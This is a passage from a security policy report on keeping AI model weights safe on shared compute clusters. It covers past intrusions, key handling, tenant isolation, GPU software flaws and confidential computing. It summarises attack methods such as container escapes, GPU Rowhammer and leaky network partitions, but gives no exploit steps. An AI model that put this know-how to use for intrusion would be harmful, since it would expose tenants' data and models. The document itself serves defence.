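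Microsoft identified the intruders as a group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government had already attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, as the Cyber Safety Review Board notes. CISA describes the group as Russian state-sponsored. The full extent of the intrusion is less clear. In its March statement, Microsoft did not say how many customers had secrets exposed, and it described the attack as ongoing.

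The intruders first reached an old test account that had no multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Provides Defense Guidance After Nation-State Compromise* (2024). Microsoft promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems at once, even where this disrupted its business.

The case shows that the operator's ordinary correspondence also matters to the security of a shared cluster, though diagrams of the management layer tend to omit it. A tenant whose run has failed will send the operator's engineers logs and settings and, if careless, a password or key. These then stay in the operator's email, which several governments may want to read. Tenants should keep secrets out of emails and support requests, and an operator's office network should hold nothing that gives access to a tenant's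 systems.

### The 2020 break-ins at European supercomputers

Unlike the two Microsoft cases, which concern a company's cloud and mail, the 2020 break-ins hit machines shared by researchers from many countries. In May 2020, just under a dozen European supercomputers went offline at about the same time, according to RWTH Aachen's *Protecting the HPC account with MFA* (2023). They included ARCHER, the British national machine in Edinburgh, and systems at Jülich, the German centre that now runs JUPITER. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* also lists sites in Barcelona and Dresden. CSCS (2020), Switzerland's national centre, announced that it had detected malicious activity and closed external access, but was still calculating the country's weather forecasts.

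In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz centre near Munich, said that the intruders had apparently hijacked user accounts, moved from local computers to the supercomputer and then spread from centre to centre. Scientific cooperation made this possible. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) notes that heavy users hold accounts on as many machines as they can, and that an administrator cannot check whether a user protects a login key properly at home.

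Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose machine had 400 users. Bath took the machine offline on 13 May and brought it back on 22 May without knowing how the intruders had gained full control of it, so it could not be sure it had fixed the problem. Davenport criticises how slowly warnings travelled. Jülich told the German branch of the manufacturer Cray, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh. Bath's own emails about the incident ended up in spam folders.

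Nobody has publicly established who was behind the break-ins, or whether one group carried them all out. In an advisory quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of academic computing centres, described a malicious group that wanted processors for mining cryptocurrency, but EGI (2020) later mentioned mining software only "in some instances". Davenport and others suspected that the mining was camouflage. Kranzlmüller could neither confirm nor exclude mining, doubted that the intruders wanted coronavirus research, and knew of no evidence for the suspicion that fell on China. MELANI, the Swiss government's information security centre, could not determine the motive or goal. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that EGI's team had been unable to confirm how the intruders stole the login credentials.

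The case is good evidence of the risks of sharing, though it is weak evidence about state attackers. If criminals looking for free computing power could move between so many national centres, a patient intelligence service could probably do the same with less chance of being noticed.

The centres responded mainly by replacing credentials. The Leibniz centre gave all users new passwords and keys, and planned to admit them only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., when its staff could watch more closely. Duo reported that ARCHER returned on 21 May and required both a protected key and a password. VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020) shows that the Flemish centres cancelled every user's key as a precaution, although they had found nothing abnormal on their own machines. At Bath, Davenport limited the reset to people who had used the machine while the intruders were active, because a university-wide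 reset would have affected 25,000 account holders, many of them about to sit online exams.

### Making a stolen key worth less

After the Storm-0558 case, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended a set of practices, each of which at least one major cloud provider already used. The board wrote them for cloud services in general, so applying them to a training cluster extends its advice.

The first step is to keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a sealed device that signs on request and does not release the key. An intruder who reaches the module may still be able to request signatures while the access lasts, but cannot take the key and use it for years. The Board accepts that such modules may be too slow for some very large services, and for those it asks for isolated storage that releases keys as little as possible.

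Keys should also expire. The Board suggests replacing them automatically, for example every month. A thief who copied a monthly key at a random moment could use it for about two weeks on average, while Storm-0558 used a key that was seven years old. Automation matters because Microsoft abandoned its manual process after its outage. A training run takes weeks or months and a good token lasts perhaps an hour, so the job must be able to renew its own token. The right to renew then becomes a credential worth stealing, so it should cover only that job and end with it.

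For tenants, the most important requirement is that no single key covers everyone. The Board recommends tying keys to individual customers, so on a shared cluster a stolen key would expose only one tenant. Oracle's cloud requires each customer to have its own key pair for signing requests. A provider needs only the public key to check a signature, so a thief who steals the provider's records cannot use them to impersonate the customer.

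Google records many of the tokens it issues in a database and checks each one against it, so a forged token fails even if its signature is correct. The Board notes that this does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system, which matters for firms with many suppliers. Other systems bind a token to a particular request or session, so a copy does not work elsewhere.

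### Separate management networks

A separate network for service processors protects them only if the machines and accounts that can enter it are secure. No tenant's job should be able to reach this management network. Administrators should enter it only from computers they use for nothing else, never directly from the network where they read their email, and should log in with two-factor authentication.

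Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, a fixed component that verifies each piece of software before it runs, starting with the firmware. On a shared cluster, the operator should also check or rewrite a server's firmware whenever the server changes tenants. Tenants should require this in the contract, because it takes time that the operator could otherwise sell.

Updating a cluster promptly is difficult. Davenport writes that clearing Bath's machine of jobs before an update could take a week or more, and that it got updates only about once a year. An operator has a stronger reason to delay updates during a training run of several months. Bath's later system has duplicate control machines, so staff can update one set while the other keeps working. A commercial cluster could do the same for its management layer even when it cannot interrupt the accelerators.

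A separate management network for each tenant would be safer still, but the operator could no longer move machines freely between customers, which is much of the commercial reason for sharing. A compromise is to separate the administrators' authority, so that staff who look after one tenant have no standing access to another's machines, and certain commands need the approval of the tenant whose machines they affect. Guo and Tomlinson already want a person to approve critical actions, such as putting a new model into service. Extending this to require a tenant's approval for new firmware on its servers goes beyond their draft.

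### Zero trust

Guo and Tomlinson, writing for NIST, describe zero trust as a framework that treats breaches as inevitable and trusts nobody by default. It requires continuous checks of the identity and permissions of every user, device, application and workflow, including those already inside the network. If the supercomputing centres breached in 2020 had worked this way, a login at one centre would have given an intruder little access to the others.

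Whether zero trust prevents an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the model depends on the component, so Guo and Tomlinson's claim that it does is too strong. Storm-0558's tokens passed a check because the group had a key that the check relied on. Zero trust moves trust from the network to the identity system, which is an improvement only if the identity system is better protected than the network was.

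The principle suits the access and management zones best, where a delay of a fraction of a second for an extra check hardly matters. Inside a running job, such checks would slow the links between accelerators too much, so a realistic requirement would put the checks at the edge of each tenant's group of machines.

### Logs that tenants can see

The State Department detected the Storm-0558 intrusion because it had paid extra for logs showing who had accessed its email. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that every access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider, produce a log that the customer can read at no extra charge and that is kept for at least six months. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommends keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires. Microsoft's standard 30-day retention is one reason to think the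 2023 intrusion may have begun before the date the company published.

The operator of a training cluster could give each tenant a record of every time an administrator opened the tenant's storage, changed its machines or used a service processor on them. The operator would have to filter these records, because a full log of a shared scheduler would show every tenant when its competitors train and on how many chips.

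The operator writes the log, and an intruder who controls the management layer may be able to edit or stop it. A tenant can limit this by receiving a copy as events happen and storing it on its own systems, where later changes on the operator's side do not affect it. A dishonest operator could still fail to record an event at all. Logs are therefore good evidence against an outsider or a single corrupt administrator, but much weaker evidence against an operator acting as a whole, perhaps on a government's orders.

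### Who should hold the keys

Tenants who distrust the operator often ask to hold their own keys. Here this mostly means the keys that encrypt stored files, rather than the signing keys that prove identity. Letting tenants hold the encryption keys changes who can read a checkpoint.

| Who holds the encryption key | Who can no longer read stored checkpoints | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Someone who steals a disk | Everything, to an intruder in the management layer or a host with a court order |
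| The tenant, inside the operator's key service | Also operator staff without rights over that service | Stored files, if an intruder controls the key service or can pose as the tenant |
| The tenant, in its own module elsewhere | Also the operator acting alone | Weights in use, and the run itself if the module fails |
| Several parties, each with a share | Also any one shareholder acting alone | Weights in use, and stored files if enough shareholders cooperate |

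If the tenant holds the encryption keys outside the site, then backups, discarded disks and copies that the operator makes for its own convenience are unreadable to anyone who has only the storage. A tenant that leaves can destroy the keys instead of trusting the operator to delete every copy. If the host country's police seize the storage, they cannot read the files.

Customer-held keys protect a checkpoint in storage, but the machines must decrypt it to resume a run. The weights then sit in the accelerators' memory, usually unencrypted, where an operator that controls the machines can in principle access them. Confidential computing is designed to close this gap but has weaknesses of its own. Customer-held keys also do not stop an operator from deleting files or interrupting the run.

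Tenant-held encryption keys can also be exposed through the operator's identity system. If the tenant's key module releases a key to anyone that system authenticates, an attacker who has stolen the operator's signing key can request it. A tenant that holds its own keys should therefore also verify requesters' identities independently of the operator. This adds work, because the key module must respond whenever the cluster saves or loads a checkpoint. If the tenant protects its keys poorly, the weak point moves from the operator to the tenant. The 2020 break-ins spread through credentials that users managed themselves.

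Where several parties own the weights, as in the allied partnership that Belfield proposes, each may object to another holding the only key. They can split the key so that, for example, any two of three members can unlock a file together but none can alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 5 percent chance each year of losing its share to a spy. The chance that a spy gets at least two shares is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. Giving each member a complete key would raise the annual risk to about 14 percent, because a spy would need only one. The assumption of independence is doubtful if all three buy the same module from the same supplier.

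Holding a key elsewhere also changes which government can demand it. Suppose ByteDance kept the keys in Singapore for its work at Glomfjord. Under a Norwegian order, Nscale could hand over only encrypted files from storage, but a Singaporean order could compel ByteDance's subsidiary to hand over the key. While the job was running, an intruder who had taken over Nscale's administrator accounts might be able to read the data without either government's help.

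## Keeping tenants apart on shared hardware

Tenant isolation means the measures that keep one tenant from reading, altering or disturbing another's work. Every tenant already runs software on the cluster with the operator's permission, so a hostile tenant may not need the operator's accounts to reach another's job and may only have to get past these measures. Isolation matters most against a tenant backed by a government, but it also limits the damage when an outsider takes over a careless tenant's account, as intruders apparently did at European supercomputers in 2020.

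### Degrees of separation

The table lists the common arrangements from weakest to strongest. RAND has not graded these arrangements, so the last column is a rough estimate based on its attacker grades. It assumes that the attack starts from a neighbouring tenant and that the operator has set everything up correctly.

| Arrangement | What tenants still share | Cost in use of the hardware | Whom it plausibly stops |
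|---|---|---|---|
| Containers on one server | The operating system's kernel and the accelerator driver, plus everything in the rows below | Almost none | OC1, and OC2 if the software is current |
| Virtual machines on one server | Processors, memory chips and the hypervisor, plus everything below | Usually a few percent of speed | OC2 |
| Whole servers | The fast network and storage, plus everything below | Idle chips in part-filled servers | OC2 and some of OC3 |
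| Whole servers in their own network partition | Switches, cables and the management layer, plus everything below | Idle servers are harder to lend out | Most of OC3 |
| A separate hall or site | The operator's staff, suppliers and the host state; for a hall, also the building | Tenants cannot pool spare machines or quiet periods | Most of OC3, and some of OC4 if the management layer is also separate |

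A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and the operating system gives it a restricted view of the server. Containers start in seconds and add almost no overhead, so AI developers use them for much of their work. However, all the containers on a server normally share one kernel, and those that use accelerators also share a driver, the software that controls the chips. A tenant who exploits a serious flaw in either can take control of the server and everything other tenants run on it.

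A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs several of them on one server and decides which memory and devices each can use. An attacker with full control of a virtual machine must still find a flaw in the hypervisor to escape it, and the hypervisor exposes much less to tenants than a full kernel does. Tenants still share processors and memory chips, so one may be able to infer something about another's data from its effects on the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson list such side-channel attacks among the threats to shared sites.

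When a tenant rents whole servers, nobody else's software runs on them at the same time, but the previous tenant may have left malicious firmware behind.

They are also of limited use if the next tenant's servers can reach them over the network. In a partitioned network, the switches block traffic between different tenants' servers. Tenants still share the switches, so a wrong setting can undo the separation.

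A separate hall gives a tenant its own switches and storage, and makes a separate management layer practical. Companies that share only a building still depend on the same power and cooling, and according to Lawfare, flaws in cooling systems and elsewhere sometimes let one tenant disrupt another.

There is little public evidence on how well operators keep tenants apart in practice. Some comes from *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), for which the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. (A neocloud is a company, like Nscale, that specialises in renting out AI computing power.) The testers escaped from containers and virtual machines on shared servers, saw details of other tenants through badly separated networks and storage, and in some cases could read other tenants' data. At one provider, they could run code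 in another tenant's environment, which they demonstrated on a second account of their own. That provider had used one set of control software for several tenants, against the supplier's advice, and much of the cluster's software was more than two years old. It has since updated the software and followed the advice.

The tests exposed customer information from banks, universities, AI labs and the intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. The providers have since confirmed fixes, or the testers have checked them. SemiAnalysis ranks these companies and sells research about them, so it benefits from striking findings. Its article also does not establish how common each weakness is. But the testers used only flaws and mistakes that were already publicly known, and a state that knew of undisclosed flaws would presumably get further.

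### Flaws in accelerator software

Containers need extra software to use an accelerator. For Nvidia chips this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which has had a serious flaw in each of the last three years. The table lists the main flaws, with their numbers in the public register of known flaws (CVE) and their severity from 0 to 10.

| Flaw | Published | Severity | Toolkit version with the fix |
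|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | 1.17.4, after an incomplete first patch |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 2025 | 8.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

The cloud security company Wiz found the 2024 flaw and reported it to Nvidia on 1 September. Nvidia released a patch on 26 September, according to SecurityWeek. Wiz reported that someone who controlled the contents of a container could escape from it and gain full access to the server. At some cloud providers, this could have let them take over an entire cluster shared by several tenants. The first patch could be bypassed, and The Hacker News (2025) lists the bypass as a separate flaw, the second in the table.

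Wiz also discovered the third flaw, which had much the same effect. It warned that an attacker could have stolen or altered the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. The fourth flaw could let an attacker run code, gain higher privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists versions up to 1.19.0 as affected, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54722 · Nvidia · Container Toolkit+1* (2026) gives the score.

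Techzine's *Nvidia vulnerability puts 35% of cloud environments at risk* reports that the 2024 flaw affected 35 percent of cloud environments, and its *Critical vulnerability NVIDIAScape threatens AI ecosystem* puts the figure for the 2025 flaw at 37 percent. These figures are best read as a measure of how widely the software is used, because many of those environments belong to a single customer, where an escape from a container does not expose anyone else's data.

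Patches help only where operators install them. On 17 July 2025 EGI, the federation of academic computing centres, gave its members until 24 July to fix the NVIDIA Container Toolkit or remove it, and sites that failed to act risked suspension. EGI's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) also covers a companion flaw with a score of 8.5. About a year later, Nanos and colleagues could still use the July 2025 flaw to get out of containers at several commercial providers. Tenants on commercial clusters have only their contracts to enforce patching. A fixed deadline for critical patches, with a right to leave if the operator misses it, would give them leverage similar to EGI's.

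Wiz concluded that containers should never be the only barrier between tenants. SecurityWeek quotes its advice to assume that a flaw exists and to use at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. In tests by Nanos and colleagues, escaping from a container at several providers led only into a virtual machine, which limited how far the problem could spread.

Layers of isolation add up only if they fail independently. If a container and a virtual machine each had an independent one-in-ten chance of containing a flaw that the attacker could use, the chance that both did would be one in a hundred. On a machine with accelerators, though, both barriers may depend on the same vendor's drivers. On 30 September 2026, Nvidia disclosed 114 flaws in its graphics software, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Of these, 98 were in the display driver, and Nvidia rated 63 of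 them high and 35 medium. At least one flaw in the software that divides a graphics processor among virtual machines was critical.

Attackers have also exploited driver flaws. NHN Cloud, a large provider in South Korea, announced on 6 December 2026 that intruders had used flaws in Nvidia's drivers to get into containers in its Gwangju region and had installed malware. The company found signs that some customers' virtual machines on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). It has not confirmed any theft of personal data. It blocked the intruders' addresses and disabled part of a compromised management tool. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that NHN also runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in the same city. The company has not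 disclosed which flaw the intruders used, so other operators cannot tell whether their current drivers are safe.

It is unclear whether AI is behind the stream of flaws. Nanos and colleagues expected AI tools to have caused a surge in published flaws, but up to August 2026 they found no surge in the main programs they rely on, including Nvidia's driver. Published flaws did rise across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software as a whole, though the team thinks heavier use is a more likely cause than AI tools. Their count does not include the large batch of flaws Nvidia published in September.

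### Divided accelerators and leftover data

An operator can let tenants take turns on a whole accelerator, or it can cut the chip into fixed slices, each with its own processing units and memory. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips allow up to seven slices. Slicing separates tenants better because the hardware keeps each one to its own part of the memory. Either way, tenants share the same driver, firmware and power supply.

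Tenants on the same graphics processor also share its memory chips. Guo and Tomlinson cite *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), which showed that Rowhammer, a physical weakness long known in ordinary computer memory, also affects graphics processors. It lets one program corrupt data it has no right to access, and the researchers used it to make AI models much less accurate. This is sabotage rather than theft, and it could pass for silent data corruption. The usual remedy is error-correcting memory, which repairs isolated wrong bits but slightly reduces speed or capacity. It is less necessary for security if tenants never share a chip.

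Banning divided accelerators adds almost nothing to the cost of training, because a large training run uses thousands of whole chips. Dividing accelerators saves money for people who test code or answer a small number of queries, and the operator can keep separate machines for them. A rule that no accelerator holding a valuable model may serve two tenants at once is therefore probably the cheapest requirement in this area.

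Tenants can also share an accelerator one after the other. When a job ends, its weights and gradients stay in the chip's memory until something overwrites them, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next tenant may be able to read them. The operator should clear the memory before reassigning the chip rather than rely on the departing job, which may crash before it reaches its clean-up step. An accelerator with 200 gigabytes of memory and a write speed of two terabytes a second could overwrite all of it in a tenth of a second, so operators have no good commercial reason to skip this.

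Disks take longer to clear. Overwriting a 15-terabyte drive at five gigabytes a second takes 50 minutes, which the operator could otherwise sell. The usual shortcut is to keep the drive encrypted and destroy the key when the tenant leaves, as with tenant-held keys. The operator also needs to clear the server's main memory and run the firmware checks described in the last section.

### Fast networks and shared storage

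Training depends on remote direct memory access. A program registers a stretch of memory with its machine's network card, which issues a key for it. When another machine sends a request with that key, the card reads or writes the memory without involving that memory's host processor. Security software on the host processor therefore does not detect the individual transfers, so the network cards and switches have to keep tenants apart.

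Many operators have not secured these networks well. The security vendor Lava Labs ranks unsafe isolation and reuse of hardware third among the ten worst risks to AI data centres. It describes the fast networks as often unencrypted, poorly monitored and highly privileged, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured*. A vendor has an interest in alarming its customers, but Nanos and colleagues found the same kind of problem. On one cluster, the operator had made a partition for the testers but left the general partition open, and the testers could see 532 names of machines and other endpoints, including some belonging to other customers. They stopped there and told the operator to close the general partition.

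On another cluster, the testers could see 80 machines on the network, but their own four could not communicate with each other. The operator blamed the rush to hand over the cluster before it was fully set up. Both mistakes were easy to find, so a tenant could reasonably insist on checking its partition before loading any weights and again after every network change.

Nvidia also sells network cards with their own processor and operating system, and many operators use them to enforce the boundaries between tenants. Nanos and colleagues point out that the default setting gives the server's administrator access to the card. This is sensible in a company's own data centre, but when a tenant rents a whole server, the administrator is the tenant the card is meant to contain. The testers found at least one server with this access open. Operators should use Nvidia's stricter mode, which blocks access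 from the server, and reinstall the card's software between tenants, because wiping the server does not reset the card.

Tenants also share storage, which holds their checkpoints. Some storage systems in the SemiAnalysis tests did not properly enforce which tenant could open which volume. At one provider, a single credential for the monitoring system gave access to every tenant's measurements, including how busy their chips were and how much data each directory held. These measurements did not include the models themselves, but a checkpoint's size reveals the model's approximate size, and the time it was written shows when its owner is training. Tenant-held keys do not hide these details, so each tenant also needs its own storage network and its own monitoring.

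### NIST's overlay for high-performance computing

NIST Special Publication 800-234 is the nearest thing to an official rulebook for such machines. NIST's High-Performance Computing Security Working Group announced the final version on 4 May 2026, a year after the public draft. The publication is an overlay, which adapts a general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from NIST's moderate baseline, meant for systems whose breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm, and adapt 60 controls to supercomputers.

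Several controls in the draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) are relevant to tenant isolation. The last column below applies them to tenants who compete with or spy on each other, a case the overlay was not written for.

| Control | What the draft asks for | Difficulty with rival tenants |
|---|---|---|
| AC-2, accounts | Users enter only the servers that the scheduler has assigned to them; only administrators enter the management zone or log in to storage servers | All tenants depend on one scheduler |
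| CM-7, least functionality | Operators isolate users from each other's software and confine them to the access and computing zones | Containers might satisfy it |
| SC-4, shared resources | Operators clear users' data from an accelerator before the next user gets it | It does not address two users on one chip at the same time |
| SC-8, data in transit | Where internal encryption is impractical, a private network can take its place | The other tenants are already inside the private network |
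| AU-2, logging | The management zone gets the most detailed logs, the computing and storage zones the least | A neighbour's attack would probably show up first in the computing or storage zone |
| SI-2, repairing flaws | Long-running jobs may outlast the deadline for patches and need special handling | One tenant's long run can leave a flaw open for the others |

These are sensible compromises for a national laboratory, where most users are scientists the operator has approved and the main danger comes from outside. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they are compromises. They want controls that preserve performance, expect encryption inside the machine to become practical as hardware improves, and suggest that a multi-tenant system may need its own overlay.

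Such an overlay would fill a gap. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that AI data centres of any kind still lacked established standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has compared existing standards with the needs of AI data centres, but only for the case of a single tenant and a single owner. A cluster with several tenants can use SP 800-234 as a minimum if its contract also specifies the type of isolation, bars tenants from sharing a chip at the same time, and requires that other tenants be treated as outsiders on the internal network.

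### Sole use and its price

The simplest answer to most of these problems is to give a high-value tenant hardware that nobody else uses. The largest AI developers already demand something close to this. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent clusters of whole servers, insist on zero trust and generally give the operator read-only access to its own systems. One reason for sole use is that patches fix only known flaws. Isolation software that has needed a critical or near-critical repair every year probably contains more flaws that nobody has reported, and intelligence services find and buy such flaws. Sole use makes a flaw in the container toolkit or the hypervisor, known or unknown, nearly useless to another tenant.

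The argument against is mainly about money, but the sums depend heavily on what the tenant does. Three kinds of waste come into it.

Requiring tenants to take whole servers leaves a large share of chips idle only for small users. Servers for AI usually hold eight accelerators, so a researcher who needs two leaves three quarters of a server idle. A training run leaves at most seven chips idle, which would be 0.3 percent of ByteDance's 2,304 chips at Glomfjord.

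Keeping separate spares for each hall requires few extra machines. Suppose, for illustration, that on an average day 16 servers out of 1,000 are broken. If failures are independent, the number varies by about four either way (the square root of 16), so 24 spares, the average plus twice that variation, would be enough on almost every day. If the cluster is divided into four halls of 250 servers, each hall has four broken servers on average, with a variation of two, and needs eight spares. The four halls together need 32 spares, eight more than the undivided cluster, and those eight are less than one percent of all the servers.

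Idle time is much more expensive. If the owners of the first Abu Dhabi gigawatt wrote off its $30 billion cost evenly over five years, they would bear $6 billion a year before electricity and staff, and each tenth of a year that the site stood idle would waste $600 million. A tenant that reserves a cluster and uses it 60 percent of the time pays 50 percent more per useful hour than one that uses it 90 percent of the time. On a shared cluster, the operator could sell the unused hours to other tenants.

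A company that trains around the clock gives up little by refusing to share hardware, but a university or start-up with uneven work may waste a third of the capacity it pays for. Public machines such as JUPITER exist partly to smooth out uneven demand, and giving every tenant sole use of its hardware would defeat that purpose.

Whether the expense is justified also depends on the model's value. If sole use added $50 million a year and the theft of a model would cost its owner $2 billion, sole use would pay for itself once it cut the yearly chance of theft by 2.5 percentage points. There is no good public estimate of that reduction. The owner's calculation will also understate the benefit to society because, as Nevo observed, companies bear only part of the harm from a theft.

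Giving a tenant exclusive servers also has limits that more spending does not remove, because the operator still runs the management layer. On the cluster where the testers' four machines could not communicate, one of the provider's keys gave full control of every server, so exclusive servers would not have kept out someone who stole that key. Only confidential computing is meant to address this problem. A badly run private cluster may be less safe than a well-run shared one, particularly if its only tenant delays patches because no other tenants are there to complain.

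A middle option is to give a tenant sole use of whole servers, a network partition and storage for the length of a run. The operator checks the firmware and clears the memory, disks and network cards before and after. The operator can then rent the same machines to others between runs, and loses mainly the hours spent cleaning them. This would suit tenants from allied countries reasonably well. Tenants whose governments spy on each other would have more reason to want separate halls or sites, because at every handover the previous tenant could leave something behind that the checks miss.

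## Confidential computing and remote attestation

Even a tenant with exclusive servers and its own encryption keys has to decrypt its checkpoint on machines that the operator administers. Confidential computing is meant to make this safe. The processor sets up a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and its hardware blocks access by all other software on the server, including the hypervisor and the operator's tools. In remote attestation, the chips sign evidence about themselves, which the tenant uses to confirm, from another country if necessary, that the protected area exists and which software is running in it.

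Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes confidential computing as a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. In an ordinary cloud, the provider is involved in all three.

### From power-on to the first training step

Suppose a tenant wants to resume a run from an encrypted checkpoint on a server with eight Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, such as the B200 chips at Glomfjord.

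Confidential computing and remote attestation depend on a root of trust in the chip. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each accelerator during manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the server. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the accelerator accepts only NVIDIA-signed firmware at start-up, and that the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset.

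The accelerator relies on the server's main processor, from Intel or AMD, to create a confidential virtual machine and encrypt its memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds. As the processor loads the software, it calculates a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the accelerator then agree on a secret session key, which protects the traffic between them.

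Next, the accelerator signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings, and the main processor signs its measurements of the virtual machine. Nvidia runs a service that compares both with a list of known good values. A pass means that the chips are genuine, confidential mode is on and the software is the version the tenant expected.

The tenant's key module releases the checkpoint key only at this point. This fixes a weakness in tenant-held keys, because a forged login token is no longer enough to obtain the key. It does not change what software the requesting machine is running.

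During the run, the accelerator cannot directly access the virtual machine's memory, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared staging area for the accelerator to fetch and decrypt. Each message carries a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends count messages, so a replayed message fails the check. Blackwell also encrypts the links among up to eight accelerators. The previous generation, Hopper, left those links unencrypted and relied on giving all eight chips to one tenant. When the virtual machine shuts down, the hardware destroys the session keys.

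### What the operator loses and what it keeps

Once the machine is in this mode, the operator's software cannot read the tenant's memory on the main processor, the traffic to and between the accelerators, or the accelerators' memory. Even the service processor receives only anonymous readings of the accelerator's health, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. Nvidia also closes a debugging port and turns off the counters that could reveal what a program is doing.

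The same barrier applies to an intruder who has taken over the operator's accounts, or to another tenant who has escaped from their virtual machine. In confidential mode, each accelerator is assigned to one virtual machine and works only with the driver inside it, so tenants no longer share the driver in which researchers keep finding flaws.

Confidential computing appears to leave model weights unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, so their protection there depends on the chip's rules about who may read them. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the chip guards this memory with access rules and does not encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states instead that the weights stay encrypted everywhere, including in that memory. Yin and Wang's account is more convincing because they found that calculations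 inside the accelerator run at 99.8 percent of normal speed, and constant encryption and decryption would probably slow them more.

The operator can still stop the job by cutting the power or the network, refusing to start the virtual machine, or deleting the stored files. Nertney and Mandakolathur place such attacks outside the scope of confidential computing. The operator can also still observe how much data a job moves, when it runs and how much electricity it uses. Confidential computing therefore does little to stop a state from delaying a rival's model, although it makes it harder for that state to alter the run unnoticed.

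The hardware also does not check whether the software it protects is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's version of the technology, notes that the technology protects the environment and not the program inside. If a tenant installs a library that a spy has tampered with, attestation will correctly confirm that the library is running. Poisoned training data passes attestation in the same way.

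Confidential computing also makes it harder for the operator to defend the site against malicious tenants, because it can see less of what they run. Guo and Tomlinson, who describe this three-way trust problem, still recommend confidential computing, and for a tenant with a valuable model that is probably right. If a tenant answers to a hostile government, however, the operator would have to rely on watching network traffic at the edge of that tenant's machines.

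### What it costs

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. The delays come from moving data or commands between protected chips, so the slowdown depends on how often a job does this.

The main processor hands work to the accelerator in many small portions. Asad and Grunseid found that each hand-over takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one test, the software made about 185 hand-overs per round of output, which added roughly 2.2 milliseconds, or about 50 percent, to a 4.5-millisecond round. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In an artificial test, complete bundling cut the slowdown to 4 percent.

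Encrypting traffic between accelerators takes 10 to 18 percent of the links' capacity regardless of the software, so this overhead is harder to reduce. Training uses these links at every step.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a much larger slowdown. It split training data among four accelerators, each with its own copy of the model, so many small exchanges of gradients had to be encrypted and checked. Even after tuning, training GPT-2-XL, a small model by today's standards, took about three times as long as it did without protection.

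The table gives lost output for answering queries and extra time per step for training.

| Work | Accelerators | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, software adapted to confidential mode | One B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Queries, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Queries to a large model, long answers | Four B200s | About 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
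| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, short answers | Eight B200s | About 14% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Queries to a very large model, adapted software | A B300 server | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Queries, mostly standard software | B300 | 13–27% | Yin and Wang |
| Training, two models of about 40 billion weights | Eight B200s | 11% and 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training with less precise, 8-bit numbers | Eight B200s | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
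| Training GPT-2-XL | Four | About three times as long | Lee and colleagues |

Most of these numbers come from companies that sell confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work at Phala. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but the average across its own fourteen test conditions is about 96 percent. Yin and Wang relied mostly on single runs, but they showed that changing one setting recovered 57 percent of the loss in one workload, so the difference between 3 and 27 percent seems to come largely from the software.

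For answering queries, the overhead of confidential mode is small enough to make it a standard requirement. That would suit a site like Stargate UAE, which seems likely to spend much of its time running finished models. The overhead is higher for training. If the 13 percent slowdown applied to the whole first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which depreciates by about $6 billion a year, the lost capacity would be worth about $700 million a year.

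### Training at cluster scale

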